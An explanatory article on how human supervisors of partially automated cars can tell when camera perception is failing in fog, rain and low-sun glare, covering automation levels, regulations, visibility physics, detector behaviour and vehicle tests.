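# How human supervisors recognise failing camera perception in fog, rain and glare

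## What does the human supervisor have to do?

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed, using cameras to detect the lane, traffic and pedestrians ahead. In most of them, a human supervisor remains responsible for the driving the whole time. The supervisor watches the road and the car, and steps in when the system makes a mistake. Fog, heavy rain and low sun make this harder because they degrade both the camera's picture and the supervisor's own view, though not always equally. The car may keep steering smoothly after its cameras have stopped detecting what lies ahead, so the supervisor has to notice the problem without any help from the car.

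### From camera image to brakes

The conventional design splits driving into stages. Cameras record the road many times a second. Perception software, usually a neural network trained on many road images, identifies lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians and estimates their positions. Localisation software works out the car's own position. Planning software then chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, and control software turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that errors in this design pass from one stage to the next and accumulate.

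Weather affects perception, the first stage in the chain. If fog washes out the contrast between a grey lorry and the grey air behind it, the perception software may not detect the lorry. The planning software then receives a description of an empty road and plans correctly for it. The steering and brakes still work normally, so a smooth ride is not evidence that the cameras are working.

Some newer systems replace the chain with a single network that maps sensor input directly to driving commands, an approach called end-to-end driving. Bad weather still affects these systems because it degrades the same images. Atakishiyev and colleagues credit end-to-end driving with gains in safety and efficiency, but it is harder to explain because the network may not have separate stages that someone could inspect for the missing lorry.

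### Level 2 and Level 3

How much the human supervisor must watch depends on the level of automation. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control. A one-page chart from SAE International (2021) states the Level 2 duty as "You must constantly supervise" and the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive".

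The levels describe the role that a feature's design gives to the person, regardless of what the person actually does, though they are easy to misread as grades of quality. They apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can offer several levels. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control. Monitoring is still the driver's role, and the driver is neglecting it. The label "Level 2" doesn't indicate how well a car's cameras cope with rain.

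Every feature also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its maker designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A supervisor needs to know who has to notice when the car leaves that domain.

At Level 3, it is mostly the system's job to recognise when the driver needs to take over. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation lists bad weather and missing lane markings among the events that may require a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the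 car must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as coming to a stop. However, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* warns that in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, the driver may have to take over without any request.

At Level 2, the supervisor is the driver. The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), since amended, asks manufacturers to describe their systems' limits and suggests considering fog, mist, precipitation and light conditions, among other things. The system must "aim to" detect when it has passed such a limit, a phrase the regulation reserves for things a system may not always achieve. If the system cannot detect one of its declared limits, the manufacturer must document this and persuade the approval authority that the car is still safe to operate. The requirement is stricter for a sensor that is misaligned or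 blocked, for example by mud, which an active system must be able to detect.

### In the driver's seat, on the payroll, or somewhere else

A private driver using Level 2 must first decide whether switching the system on is appropriate, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, so declining to use it in fog is part of the supervisor's job. Once the system is on, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

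A safety operator is paid to supervise an automated vehicle during testing or early service. The developer may intend the vehicle to drive one day with nobody aboard, but while its software is unproven, the operator's duty in practice resembles that of a Level 2 driver, who must watch constantly and not count on a request to take over. Unlike a private driver, the operator has an employer who can provide training, limit the length of a shift and call off a drive because of the forecast.

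Remote operators work away from the vehicle. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reports that the 2021 revision of the SAE standard added terms for this kind of support. Some remote operators drive the vehicle over a data link, while others only advise it, for example by confirming that it may pass an obstruction. They generally see the road through the vehicle's own cameras, so fog that causes the software to fail may also prevent the operator from checking it. Somebody in the car can see the road directly and hear the rain. A remote operator who joins only when the vehicle requests help also depends on the vehicle detecting that it needs help.

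### Announced limits and silent failures

At an announced limit, the system detects a situation it cannot handle and issues a takeover request. In a silent failure, it stays engaged and gives no warning, but does not respond correctly to the road. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, attribute silent failures either to perception software that does not detect the hazard or to a planned path that runs into it. In their judgement, which is not based on a count of events on the road, silent failures are probably more common than announced limits at Level 2, although most takeover research starts from a request.

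Heavy fog may trigger a warning one morning, while slightly thinner fog the next morning hides a pedestrian from the same car's cameras without triggering one. Much therefore depends on whether the software can tell that its cameras are impaired. The US road-safety regulator is also examining this in its investigation of Tesla.

A third case, in which the automation switches off without warning, often gets mixed in with silent failures. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) calls quiet failure the worst case and cites an experiment in which 75% of participants could not prevent the car from leaving its lane after such a switch-off. But that system had stopped steering. A car whose camera has missed a lorry in fog is still steering, probably rather well, so the driver does not even have drift as a clue.

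### Four steps, and how each can fail

The supervisor must notice a sign of trouble, understand that it concerns the camera, predict what the car will miss, and act in time. These steps follow a standard account of situation awareness, which Wang and colleagues also adopt. In that account, drivers must perceive their surroundings, understand them and predict what will happen next before they can choose an action.

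In a hypothetical example, a driver is travelling on a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, with a Level 2 system engaged. There is a fog bank 600 metres ahead, and inside it a lorry is moving at 54 km/h. A person could see the lorry only from about 60 metres away. The camera will not detect it in time, and the car will give no warning.

A driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else may not notice the fog. It thickens gradually, and the car holds its lane as it did in clear air because the markings just in front of the bonnet are still visible.

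Supervisors may also notice the fog but think it affects only human eyes, not the car's cameras, and feel glad that the car is helping.

A driver who realises that fog affects the camera can still predict the wrong failure. For example, a driver whose system once lost the lane markings in heavy rain may grip the wheel and wait for the car to wander, while the car stays in the middle of its lane and keeps driving towards a lorry ahead.

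Finally, a driver may do all of this correctly but wait too long for confirmation. The car is closing on the lorry at 15 metres per second, and the lorry comes into view four seconds before a collision. Both UN regulations consider a collision imminent when avoiding it requires braking at 5 metres per second squared or more. At that rate, the car closes about 22 metres of the gap while slowing to the lorry's speed. This leaves the driver roughly two and a half seconds to recognise the lorry, realise that the car is not slowing and move a foot to the brake pedal. Braking harder allows slightly more time, if the road is dry enough.

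Everything described so far is a reaction to a failure. A supervisor can also anticipate one by acting on the conditions before the car has done anything wrong. In the invented drive, the fog bank was visible 20 seconds before the car reached it, which is ample time to slow down and switch the system off. The time budget runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the moment when a crash can no longer be avoided, so it depends on what the supervisor can use as a sign. If the system announces a limit, its takeover request serves as the sign, but in a silent failure the supervisor has to find one.

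Experiments have mostly examined how drivers react to failures, or whether they anticipate hazards on the road rather than failures of perception. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator at a fixed 50 km/h and had the automation steer towards a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect the rider. The researchers were studying how much control and responsibility drivers felt. They had told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions, and it failed in every automated trial, so the study offers little evidence on whether an unsuspecting driver would anticipate a failure. Wang and colleagues gave each of 48 drivers six silent failures, by day or at night. In three of them, the hazard was hidden at first and drivers could see only a clue, such as a parked car about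 70 metres away that a pedestrian would step out from behind. Drivers could anticipate the pedestrian from that clue, but neither experiment set out to test whether they could foresee that a camera was about to stop detecting pedestrians.

### Why watching a reliable system is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this difficulty, though it is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and rescue it when it fails. She drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Adding an alarm does not remove the problem, because somebody has to notice when the alarm is not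 working, and operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to driving, since a driver has more to look at than someone watching a dial. The argument about long periods of acceptable operation is more applicable, because a commuter may go months without seeing the car miss an obstacle, and every uneventful trip makes close watching feel less necessary.

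In its Level 2 regulation, UNECE acknowledges that the better a system is, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. Cars must therefore check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. UNECE also acknowledges that these checks cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered, so a driver thinking about a meeting would probably pass them.

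Bainbridge also argued that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for each small change until the trend can no longer be controlled. She thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because gradual, graceful decline, though usually considered a virtue in people, makes a machine's failure harder to spot. A camera system can decline this way in thickening fog, detecting vehicles at shorter and shorter distances while the car stays in the middle of its lane.

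## What do fog, rain and glare do to camera perception?

Fog shortens the distance at which a camera can detect objects, and a short formula describes this effect well. The water droplets in fog, each roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, scatter light. Some of the light travelling from a lorry towards the camera is scattered away and never arrives. The droplets between the lorry and the camera also scatter daylight into the lens, and this extra light, known as airlight, makes the lorry look paler. The effect grows with distance, until the lorry's dark parts look as bright as the fog behind it.

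### Fog

Koschmieder's law, which the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder published in the 1920s, gives the contrast that survives:

C = C0 · exp(−βd)

Here C0 is the contrast between an object and its background at close range, C is the contrast at distance d, and β is the extinction coefficient, a measure of how much light each metre of fog removes. If β is 0.03 per metre, each metre removes about 3% of the remaining contrast. Half the contrast is gone after 23 metres and three quarters after 46.

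By convention, visibility distance is the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains. From the equation, this distance is about 3/β, so a visibility of 100 metres means a β of 0.03 per metre. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of computer-generated driving scenes, uses the same 5% threshold. Its fog software simulates visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres by applying Koschmieder's model to each pixel, mixing the pixel's colour with the fog's according to distance.

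A detector usually needs more contrast than the minimum. If it needed 20% of the original contrast, to take an illustrative figure, it would detect an object from about 54 metres in fog with 100 metres of visibility, and from about 27 metres with 50 metres of visibility. These distances depend heavily on the assumed threshold. With 100 metres of visibility, a detector that needed 10% would reach 77 metres, and one that needed 50% would reach only 23. Real networks have no single threshold, because the size and shape of the object also matter.

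Detecting an obstacle at 54 metres leaves a car travelling at 100 km/h very little room to stop. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a test protocol from Europe's consumer safety-rating programme, requires a dry track with a peak braking coefficient of at least 0.9. A car that used all of that grip would stop from 100 km/h in about 44 metres. That leaves 10 metres, or about a third of a second, for the software to confirm the detection and the brakes to build up force. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which is more realistic for a wet road, stopping takes 77 metres. Even if the car began braking at the instant of detection, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 55 km/h. If the brakes took one second to take effect, the car could stop in time at that deceleration only from about 67 km/h or less.

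Detection distance also depends on the object's own contrast. A black object against bright fog has a contrast of 1, and a detector that needs a contrast of 0.2 can find it from 54 metres. The same detector can find a pale grey lorry, with a starting contrast of 0.3, only within 14 metres. A rear fog lamp is much brighter than its surroundings, so its contrast starts far above 1 and it can be detected from farther away. Fog also reduces contrast for human eyes, though their threshold differs from a detector's.

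Researchers can seldom photograph the same scene in several densities of real fog, so most recent experiments add synthetic fog to clear images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) did this for a detector that finds drones rather than road users. The detector's recall, the share of objects present that it found, fell from 92% in clear air to 38% at the third-lightest fog level. About a third of the total loss in its combined accuracy score occurred between clear air and the lightest fog, which a test using only clear air and heavy fog would not have shown.

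*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) found a different pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their accuracy stayed nearly level as visibility fell, then dropped to chance. The fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, is too thin to reach this drop. Its five levels correspond to median visibilities from 110 down to 55 metres, and accuracy varied by only about 2 percentage points across them, compared with 55 points over the full range of fog. A model can therefore pass a standard fog test and still fail completely in somewhat thicker fog.

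The two results need not conflict. A small drone in the sky is probably close to the detector's limit even on a clear day, whereas a large, distinct object has more contrast than the detector needs. On the same road, a detector could lose a distant pedestrian as the fog begins but still detect the car in front until the fog is dense.

Training on foggy images helps networks detect objects in fog. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), a network trained on very heavy synthetic fog found objects that a network trained on clear images missed. Networks trained on light and moderate fog also did consistently well, in some cases better than those trained only on the heaviest fog. However, training cannot recover contrast that has fallen below the sensor's noise.

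Synthetic fog is also an approximation. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes how it fades detail, shifts colours and hides objects according to their distance, but good detection scores on such images cannot show that the fog looks real. Real fog comes in patches, wets the windscreen and reflects the car's own headlights back at the camera. The percentages above are better evidence of how detection declines than of the visibility at which a particular car's camera perception will fail.

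### Rain, spray and dirty glass

Rain falling through the air is often a minor problem for a camera. A raindrop is around a millimetre across, roughly a hundred times wider than a fog droplet, so the same amount of water blocks about a hundred times less light as rain than as fog. Moderate rain therefore lowers the contrast of distant objects much less than fog does. Drops falling close to the lens appear as pale streaks, but they are gone by the next frame.

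Raindrops on the glass stay in view longer than falling drops. Each acts as a small, badly shaped lens that bends light from one part of the scene into another part of the image. Because the camera focuses on the distance, the drop appears as a smear that can blur, distort or hide whatever is behind it. Wipers remove the drops, but new ones collect until the next stroke, so image quality improves after each stroke and then worsens.

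Speed makes this worse because a moving car runs into more rain than a parked one. In *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022) reproduced the effect in a wind tunnel with an external car camera behind a clear acrylic cover. In their set-up, the rain reaching the front of the car was 1.4 times its natural intensity at 50 km/h, 4 times at 75 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h. At these rates, light rain at 100 km/h delivered about as much water to the camera as heavy rain at 50 km/h.

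Pao and colleagues divided each image into 63 boxes and used a neural network to classify each as in focus or not. The share of boxes in focus fell as rain or speed increased, and in heavy rain at 100 km/h only small areas stayed sharp. Larger drops blurred the image more strongly, while dense small drops blurred more of it and lowered its contrast. The camera's cover had no wiper and its surface let water spread, so a camera behind a wiped windscreen should do better. They measured sharpness and did not test whether a detector could still find cars.

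*Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 pairs of real driving images, each with an ordinary image and one from a short-wave infrared camera. The study's better detector found 76% of the objects in the ordinary images from a general test set covering sun, cloud, rain and snow, but only 65% where water droplets lay on the windscreen. This drop is not typical of a wet windscreen, because the researchers had picked out images in which infrared did better. They also counted an object as present if a person could find it in either image, so some of the missed objects may have been invisible to the ordinary camera.

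Other vehicles' tyres break the water on the road into a spray of fine droplets, which scatter light more like fog than rain. The spray from a lorry hangs between it and the camera of the vehicle behind, and can persist after the rain has stopped because the road is still wet.

Rain also degrades the camera image by wetting the road. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, including back towards the car, but a film of water makes the road behave more like a mirror. At night, much of the headlight beam then reflects forwards, away from the car, so the road and its markings look darker in the image. Other vehicles' lights appear as long bright streaks on the road. A lane detector may miss a painted line among these reflections, or follow a shiny seam in the asphalt instead.

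Dirt blocks the same part of the image in every frame, so an object can disappear as it moves behind the patch and reappear on the other side. Condensation is more like a uniform veil that lowers contrast at all distances, so even a nearby object may fade. It can form on the inside of the windscreen, where wipers do not reach.

### Low sun and other glare

Each pixel in a camera sensor can record only so much light. Above that limit, the pixel is saturated and registers the same white however much more light arrives. If the low sun saturates the part of the image that contains a car, the car and the sky look the same in the data, and later processing cannot separate them.

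Glare also spreads beyond the saturated area. Some sunlight bounces between the surfaces of the lens or scatters off dust, scratches and grease on the windscreen, then lands on pixels that should be recording other parts of the scene. If a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 units against a background of 100, the contrast is 40%. When scattered sunlight adds 300 units to both, they become 360 and 400, and the contrast drops to 10%. Airlight reduces contrast in the same way in fog, but its effect grows with distance, whereas light scattered in the lens can hide a pedestrian even a few metres away.

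A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. A road with low sun ahead and a pedestrian in the shade may exceed this range. A short exposure then preserves the sky but leaves the pedestrian in near darkness, while a long one captures the pedestrian but turns the sky and wet road white. Some cameras combine short and long exposures to widen the range, but this can cause errors where something moved between the two.

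Exposure control also lags slightly, because it sets the next exposure from images the camera has already taken. At the end of a tunnel, the camera is still adjusted for darkness when daylight fills the frame. Mehra and colleagues followed two vehicles through a tunnel over about 200 frames. Detection in the ordinary images dropped sharply when glare struck near the exit, then recovered outside in normal light. Across their collection of glare images, the detector found only 33% of the objects in the ordinary images, while an equivalent detector found 72% in the infrared images. The same selection applies here as for the wet windscreens, and nearly all the usable evidence in this category concerned cars.

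The sun's exact position can matter a great deal. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes simulated drives towards a stop sign. In one, with a low sun straight ahead and a deliberately altered sign, the perception system failed to detect the sign reliably within the distance needed for safety. Because the sign was altered, the failure can't be attributed to the sun alone, but small changes in the sun's height also had a strong effect in the other simulations. On a real road, a slight bend or a change in gradient could start or end the glare.

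Artificial lights can cause similar failures. *PaniCar* (2025) examined how an emergency vehicle's flashing lights affect detection of the vehicle. One widely used detector gave its highest confidence scores when the camera was about 10 metres away. Scores were lower at closer range, where the lights saturated much of the image, and further out, towards 30 metres, where they hid the rest of the car.

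### From a poor image to a missing object

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards anything below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a lorry's score might fall from 0.9 to 0.55 as fog thickens without changing what the planning software receives. Once the score drops to 0.49, the planning software no longer receives the lorry at all. Many systems keep a lost object in memory for a few frames, but this only covers brief gaps.

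The box that a detector draws around an object may not become visibly less accurate before it disappears. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, fog reduced the number of boxes the detector drew around drones, but the remaining boxes overlapped the true positions about equally well at every fog level.

Average results hide this abruptness. Detectors lose different objects at different fog densities, so the average over thousands of images declines gradually even if each object disappears suddenly. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. Synthetic fog, rain, snow or lens flare is increased step by step in each image until the detector first fails, and those failure points are then averaged. The paper applies the measure to four detectors and seven kinds of weather and lighting.

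Camera perception stops detecting some kinds of object sooner than others. The training images that Mehra and colleagues used contained 7,531 cars but only 480 people and 60 bicycles. Pedestrians are also narrower than cars, vary more in shape and have no lights. On the general test set, the detector's average precision, a score that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, was 0.57 for cars and 0.35 for people. Where objects blended into their background, it was 0.61 for cars and 0.14 for people. Retraining a general-purpose detector on the driving images had raised its overall score but lowered its score for people from 0.40 to 0.35, possibly because the images contained so few people.

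A car can therefore keep a perfect distance from the lorry ahead in drizzle and still miss a cyclist at the kerb.

A detector's confidence scores may not be accurate in fog or glare. Engineers can adjust a detector so that about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 are real, but this accuracy may not hold in conditions that were rare in the images they used for the adjustment. The network applies the patterns it has learned to any image it receives, and it may give a high score to a reflection or a low one to a real pedestrian.

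A detector gives no score to an object it misses. In Mehra and colleagues' glare images, 87% of the objects the detector reported were real, close to the 88% on the general test set, but it missed two thirds of the objects present. Software that checked only the reported objects would have found little wrong.

### Tests with whole cars

Production cars use different detectors from those tested in laboratories, and may also combine the camera with other sensors. Motoring organisations have therefore tested complete vehicles. They have mainly tested emergency braking and lane keeping rather than Level 2 driving as a whole, but these functions rely on the same kind of camera perception.

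The best-known test is *Rained Out* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA. Cars approached a stopped vehicle in simulated moderate to heavy rain and hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). Braking distance roughly doubles between those speeds, so the car has to detect the obstacle from further away at the higher speed. With lane keeping engaged, cars strayed over the lane markings 69% of the time. Stamping the windscreen with insects, dirt and water made only a minor difference.

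ABC News' *Don't rely on safety systems in cars during bad weather* (2021) reports that the rain in the test came from a nozzle above the windscreen, fed by a tank on the car. The test therefore measured the effect of water on the glass, but not of rain in the air ahead or spray from traffic. The cars included 2020 models from Buick, Hyundai, Toyota and Volkswagen, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for cars on sale in 2026.

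The German motoring club ADAC has since run a test with fog as well as rain in an indoor weather hall. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* reports that new cars drove several times at 30 km/h towards a stationary car or a pedestrian dummy crossing the road. In dense fog, many did not detect the target reliably, and braking often only softened the collision. The Mercedes CLA, however, performed well even in dense fog and darkness.

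The low speed makes the failures more striking. At 30 km/h, moderate braking stops a car in about 7 metres, so detecting the target from 10 or 15 metres away would often have been enough. The CLA's result also shows that a production car can cope with these conditions. 4activeSystems, which supplied the test targets, gives neither crash rates nor the visibility distance in the fog, so its account does not allow a comparison with the cars AAA tested.

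Official safety ratings only partly fill the gap. Under Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol, track tests take place on a dry surface, with no rain or snow falling and more than a kilometre of visibility. In direct sunlight, the car may not drive towards the sun or away from it. Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to earn points for "robustness layers", variations that make a test more like real traffic. These include rain, fog, dirt and low sun, but Euro NCAP awards the points based on the manufacturer's own data and runs no track tests to verify them.

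Robustness layers make up about 10% of the score for frontal collisions, according to Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. In the test where a car approaches a stationary one, adverse weather is one of eight layers sharing this 10%, so it is worth little more than 1% of that test's points.

Manufacturers also have to submit only modest evidence. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three 3-to-5-second clips for every type of road user that the car supposedly detects in bad weather. Some loss of performance is acceptable if the manufacturer can justify it and the function does not become completely unavailable. The form has entries for the share of driving on dry, wet and snowy roads and under clear and cloudy skies, but none for fog. Its stated purpose is to establish whether the manufacturer made a reasonable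 effort to validate the system, and Euro NCAP does not use it to compare manufacturers' detection rates. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of how far away a car can detect a pedestrian in fog.

Track tests cover only one form of glare, from oncoming headlights. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes a pedestrian crossing at night in front of a stopped oncoming car with dipped headlights. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a current automotive camera on the track and found that darkness clearly reduced its detection rate. They left weather and sun glare to future work, though they expect weather and the appearance of objects to have a significant effect.

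Euro NCAP needs tests that different laboratories can repeat identically for every car, which is difficult because natural fog and sunlight vary from hour to hour. Palao and colleagues expect assessments from 2029 onwards to use simulation and driving on real roads to cover wider ranges of conditions, possibly including weather. Weather halls such as the one ADAC used can already produce the same fog repeatedly, but a test at 30 km/h does not show how the same cars would behave at motorway speed.

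## What can a person notice from the driver's seat?

A driver can watch the road and the weather, the way the car drives, and the picture of the surroundings that many cars show on a screen, but cannot see the detector's confidence scores. The road and weather give the earliest warning, but they do not show how well a particular car's cameras will cope. The car's behaviour and the display are more direct evidence, though they usually come later. The timings below are rough estimates for motorway speed, not measurements.

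| Sign | When the driver can notice it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Minutes before, from the time of day and the route | Good, though a slight bend can start or end the glare |
| Fog bank | Up to half a minute before by day, often not at all at night | Good for the fact that detection range will shrink, poor for how much |
| Tunnel exit | Several seconds before | Good for the place; the trouble is brief |
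| Spray | While closing on a lorry | Good while the car stays behind the lorry |
| Fading lane lines | A few seconds before | Good for steering trouble, poor for missed obstacles |
| Wandering in the lane | As it happens | Good for steering trouble, poor for missed obstacles |
| Phantom braking or unexplained slowing | As it happens | Poor, because it also happens in clear weather |
| Late braking | Very late | Good, but little time remains |
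| Object late or missing on the display | Once the driver can see the object | Fairly good, if the car normally draws such objects |
| Object flickering on the display | Sometimes before the software loses it | Uncertain |

### The road ahead

How well a weather condition predicts trouble can depend on the driver-assistance function. For *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson surveyed drivers in March 2021 about situations in which they had to turn a system off although they wanted to use it. Of 461 people who used lane-keeping assistance, 48% named weather and 45% glare. Of 1,002 who used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, 31% named weather, 6% glare and 45% dirty sensors. A likely reason for the difference is that lane keeping relies on a camera, while cruise control in many cars of that period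 relied on radar, which slush can cover but sunlight does not dazzle. In a car that uses cameras for both functions, glare could affect both.

Respondents found the survey through a Facebook advertisement, and about 85% were men, so the percentages don't describe Swedish drivers in general. The percentages are also based on what people remembered, and nobody checked whether the systems had been failing.

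Fog has no obvious point at which a driver can decide that it has become too thick. *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis from the University of Toronto (Hopkins, 2019), reviews an experiment by Dogan and colleagues in which drivers used a traffic-jam system that worked only below 50 km/h. As the jam cleared, the drivers watched the speedometer rather than the traffic, probably because 50 km/h is a definite limit, unlike "heavy traffic". A driver in fog can look for something equally definite. On German motorways, for example, the roadside marker posts stand 50 metres apart, so a driver who can see only two of them ahead has roughly 100 metres of visibility.

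A sign is also of little use to a driver who does not know what it means. In another experiment by Naujoks and colleagues that Hopkins reviews, the car issued takeover requests where lane markings ended, where temporary markings required a lane change and where the road suddenly curved sharply. Nobody had told the drivers about the system's limits beforehand. They took over, but most could not explain the reason for the requests.

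### The car and its display

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems. Several described the car moving sideways where lane markings were missing. At exits with no dotted line between the lane and the slip road, the car treated the two as one wide lane and steered for the middle. Such wandering is good evidence that the software has lost the lane, but it doesn't show whether the software is detecting obstacles, which the car can miss even while steering steadily.

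Phantom braking, which is sudden braking for no visible reason, is harder to interpret. One user's car dropped from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather, and another's braked hard in a desert with a clear view for miles. Because this happens in clear weather too, a single hard brake in drizzle is weak evidence that the drizzle caused it. A driver may also be unsure whether the car made a mistake or detected something the driver missed. After one violent swerve, a user checked the dashcam video for a person or an animal and found nothing. In fog, the driver could not be as sure that nothing was there.

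When a car brakes late, the driver may not know whether it has detected the obstacle until it is nearly too late to intervene. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h on a clear day. A driver who likes to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would start about 193 metres away. At 5 metres per second squared, the car could start 77 metres away and still stop. For about four seconds between those two points, the lack of braking could mean that the car has missed the queue, or only that it brakes later than the driver would. One Tesla user who described this dilemma estimated taking over about 80% of the time, despite being pretty sure that the car would have stopped. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the driver would first see the queue less than a second before the car reached the 77-metre point.

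A driver can resolve some of these doubts by checking the display. If a lorry is visible through the windscreen but missing from the display, the software has probably not detected it. One interviewee had to disengage the system because of an object in the road that the display did not show. Another was waiting at a railway crossing when the display showed the passing train as a line of lorries, then showed nothing, and the car began to accelerate towards the train. Neither driver mentioned bad weather, but comparing the display with the road should also work in rain.

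Drivers could also make this comparison with objects that pose no danger. If oncoming cars normally appear on the screen from far away, but in today's mist appear only when they are almost alongside, the detection range has shrunk. The driver would learn this before needing the system to detect an obstacle in their own lane. If an object flickers on the screen, its confidence score may be hovering around the threshold. However, a car may not draw everything that its software detects, so an object missing from the screen may still have been detected. The driver also has to look away from the road to check, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres during a one-second glance.

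The Tesla users gave bad weather as one reason for disengaging. One felt much less safe using the system than driving by hand whenever weather hid the road. Others said the car reacted before they did. In Canada, snow on the cameras sometimes made Autopilot switch off abruptly, with warning beeps. A driver elsewhere let the system run in heavy rain until it had given more than one or two warnings about water on the cameras, then turned it off for the rest of the storm.

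Most of the weather accounts that Nordhoff and De Winter quote are of this second kind, in which the car announced a limit. This may be because drivers can't report failures they never noticed, such as the car missing a cyclist in the rain. The researchers found their interviewees through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men. Nordhoff and De Winter list a reason for disengaging only if respondents mentioned it at least five times, but they don't say how many people disengaged in rain or how often. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the car would have coped if the driver had not intervened. The interviews are good evidence of which signs some experienced users act on, but they can't show how often those signs came before a real failure. The software they describe is at least three years old.

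### "If I cannot see, the camera cannot"

When a driver has trouble seeing in dense fog, the forward camera's view is usually poor too, because the driver's eyes and the camera look through the same air and both need contrast in visible light. The same tends to be true in heavy spray and when a low sun shines straight through the windscreen.

A driver may see less than the camera does, for example when looking through a greasy patch of windscreen while the wiper keeps the glass in front of the camera clean. Wrongly concluding that the camera is failing does little harm in this case, because a driver who cannot see the road cannot supervise and should slow down whatever the camera is detecting.

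The danger lies in turning the rule round. "If I can see, the camera can" does not follow from it, and is often false.

In rain, the driver looks through a wiped windscreen, but cameras on the sides and back of a car usually have no wiper. A drop on a side camera can hide a motorcycle in the next lane even when the driver has a clear view ahead. The driver would see the motorcycle by looking over a shoulder, but would not see the drop blocking the camera.

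The sun can also shine into a lens without bothering the driver. A driver can lower the visor, put on sunglasses or move their head a few centimetres, but the camera near the mirror can't. When the sun is low behind the car, the driver sees a well-lit road ahead while a rear-facing camera points into the glare.

Mist is subtler, because the view can seem clear to the eye and still lack the contrast that a detector needs. By Koschmieder's law, an object fades to a given contrast threshold at this distance:

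d = ln(C0 / threshold) / β

Suppose that a person needs a contrast of 5%, the conventional figure, and a detector needs 20%, the illustrative figure from earlier. The stretch of road over which the person can see an object and the detector cannot find it is then:

ln(0.20 / 0.05) / β ≈ 1.39 / β

The gap doesn't depend on the object's own contrast, C0, so it is the same for a black car and a pale lorry. It is 23 metres when visibility is 50 metres, 46 metres when visibility is 100 metres, and 92 metres when visibility is 200 metres. The stretch in which the driver's clear view is misleading is therefore longest in thin fog.

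Whether this gap matters depends on the object. With 200 metres of visibility, the detector would find a black car from 107 metres, which is just enough to stop from 100 km/h on a wet road if the brakes take a second to respond. It would find a pale grey lorry, with a starting contrast of 0.3, from only 27 metres. The driver would have seen that lorry from 119 metres and might reasonably have assumed that the detector had too. In very thin fog, a distant object's size may limit detection more than its contrast does, so these distances only illustrate how the gap changes.

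### Judging speed and distance in fog

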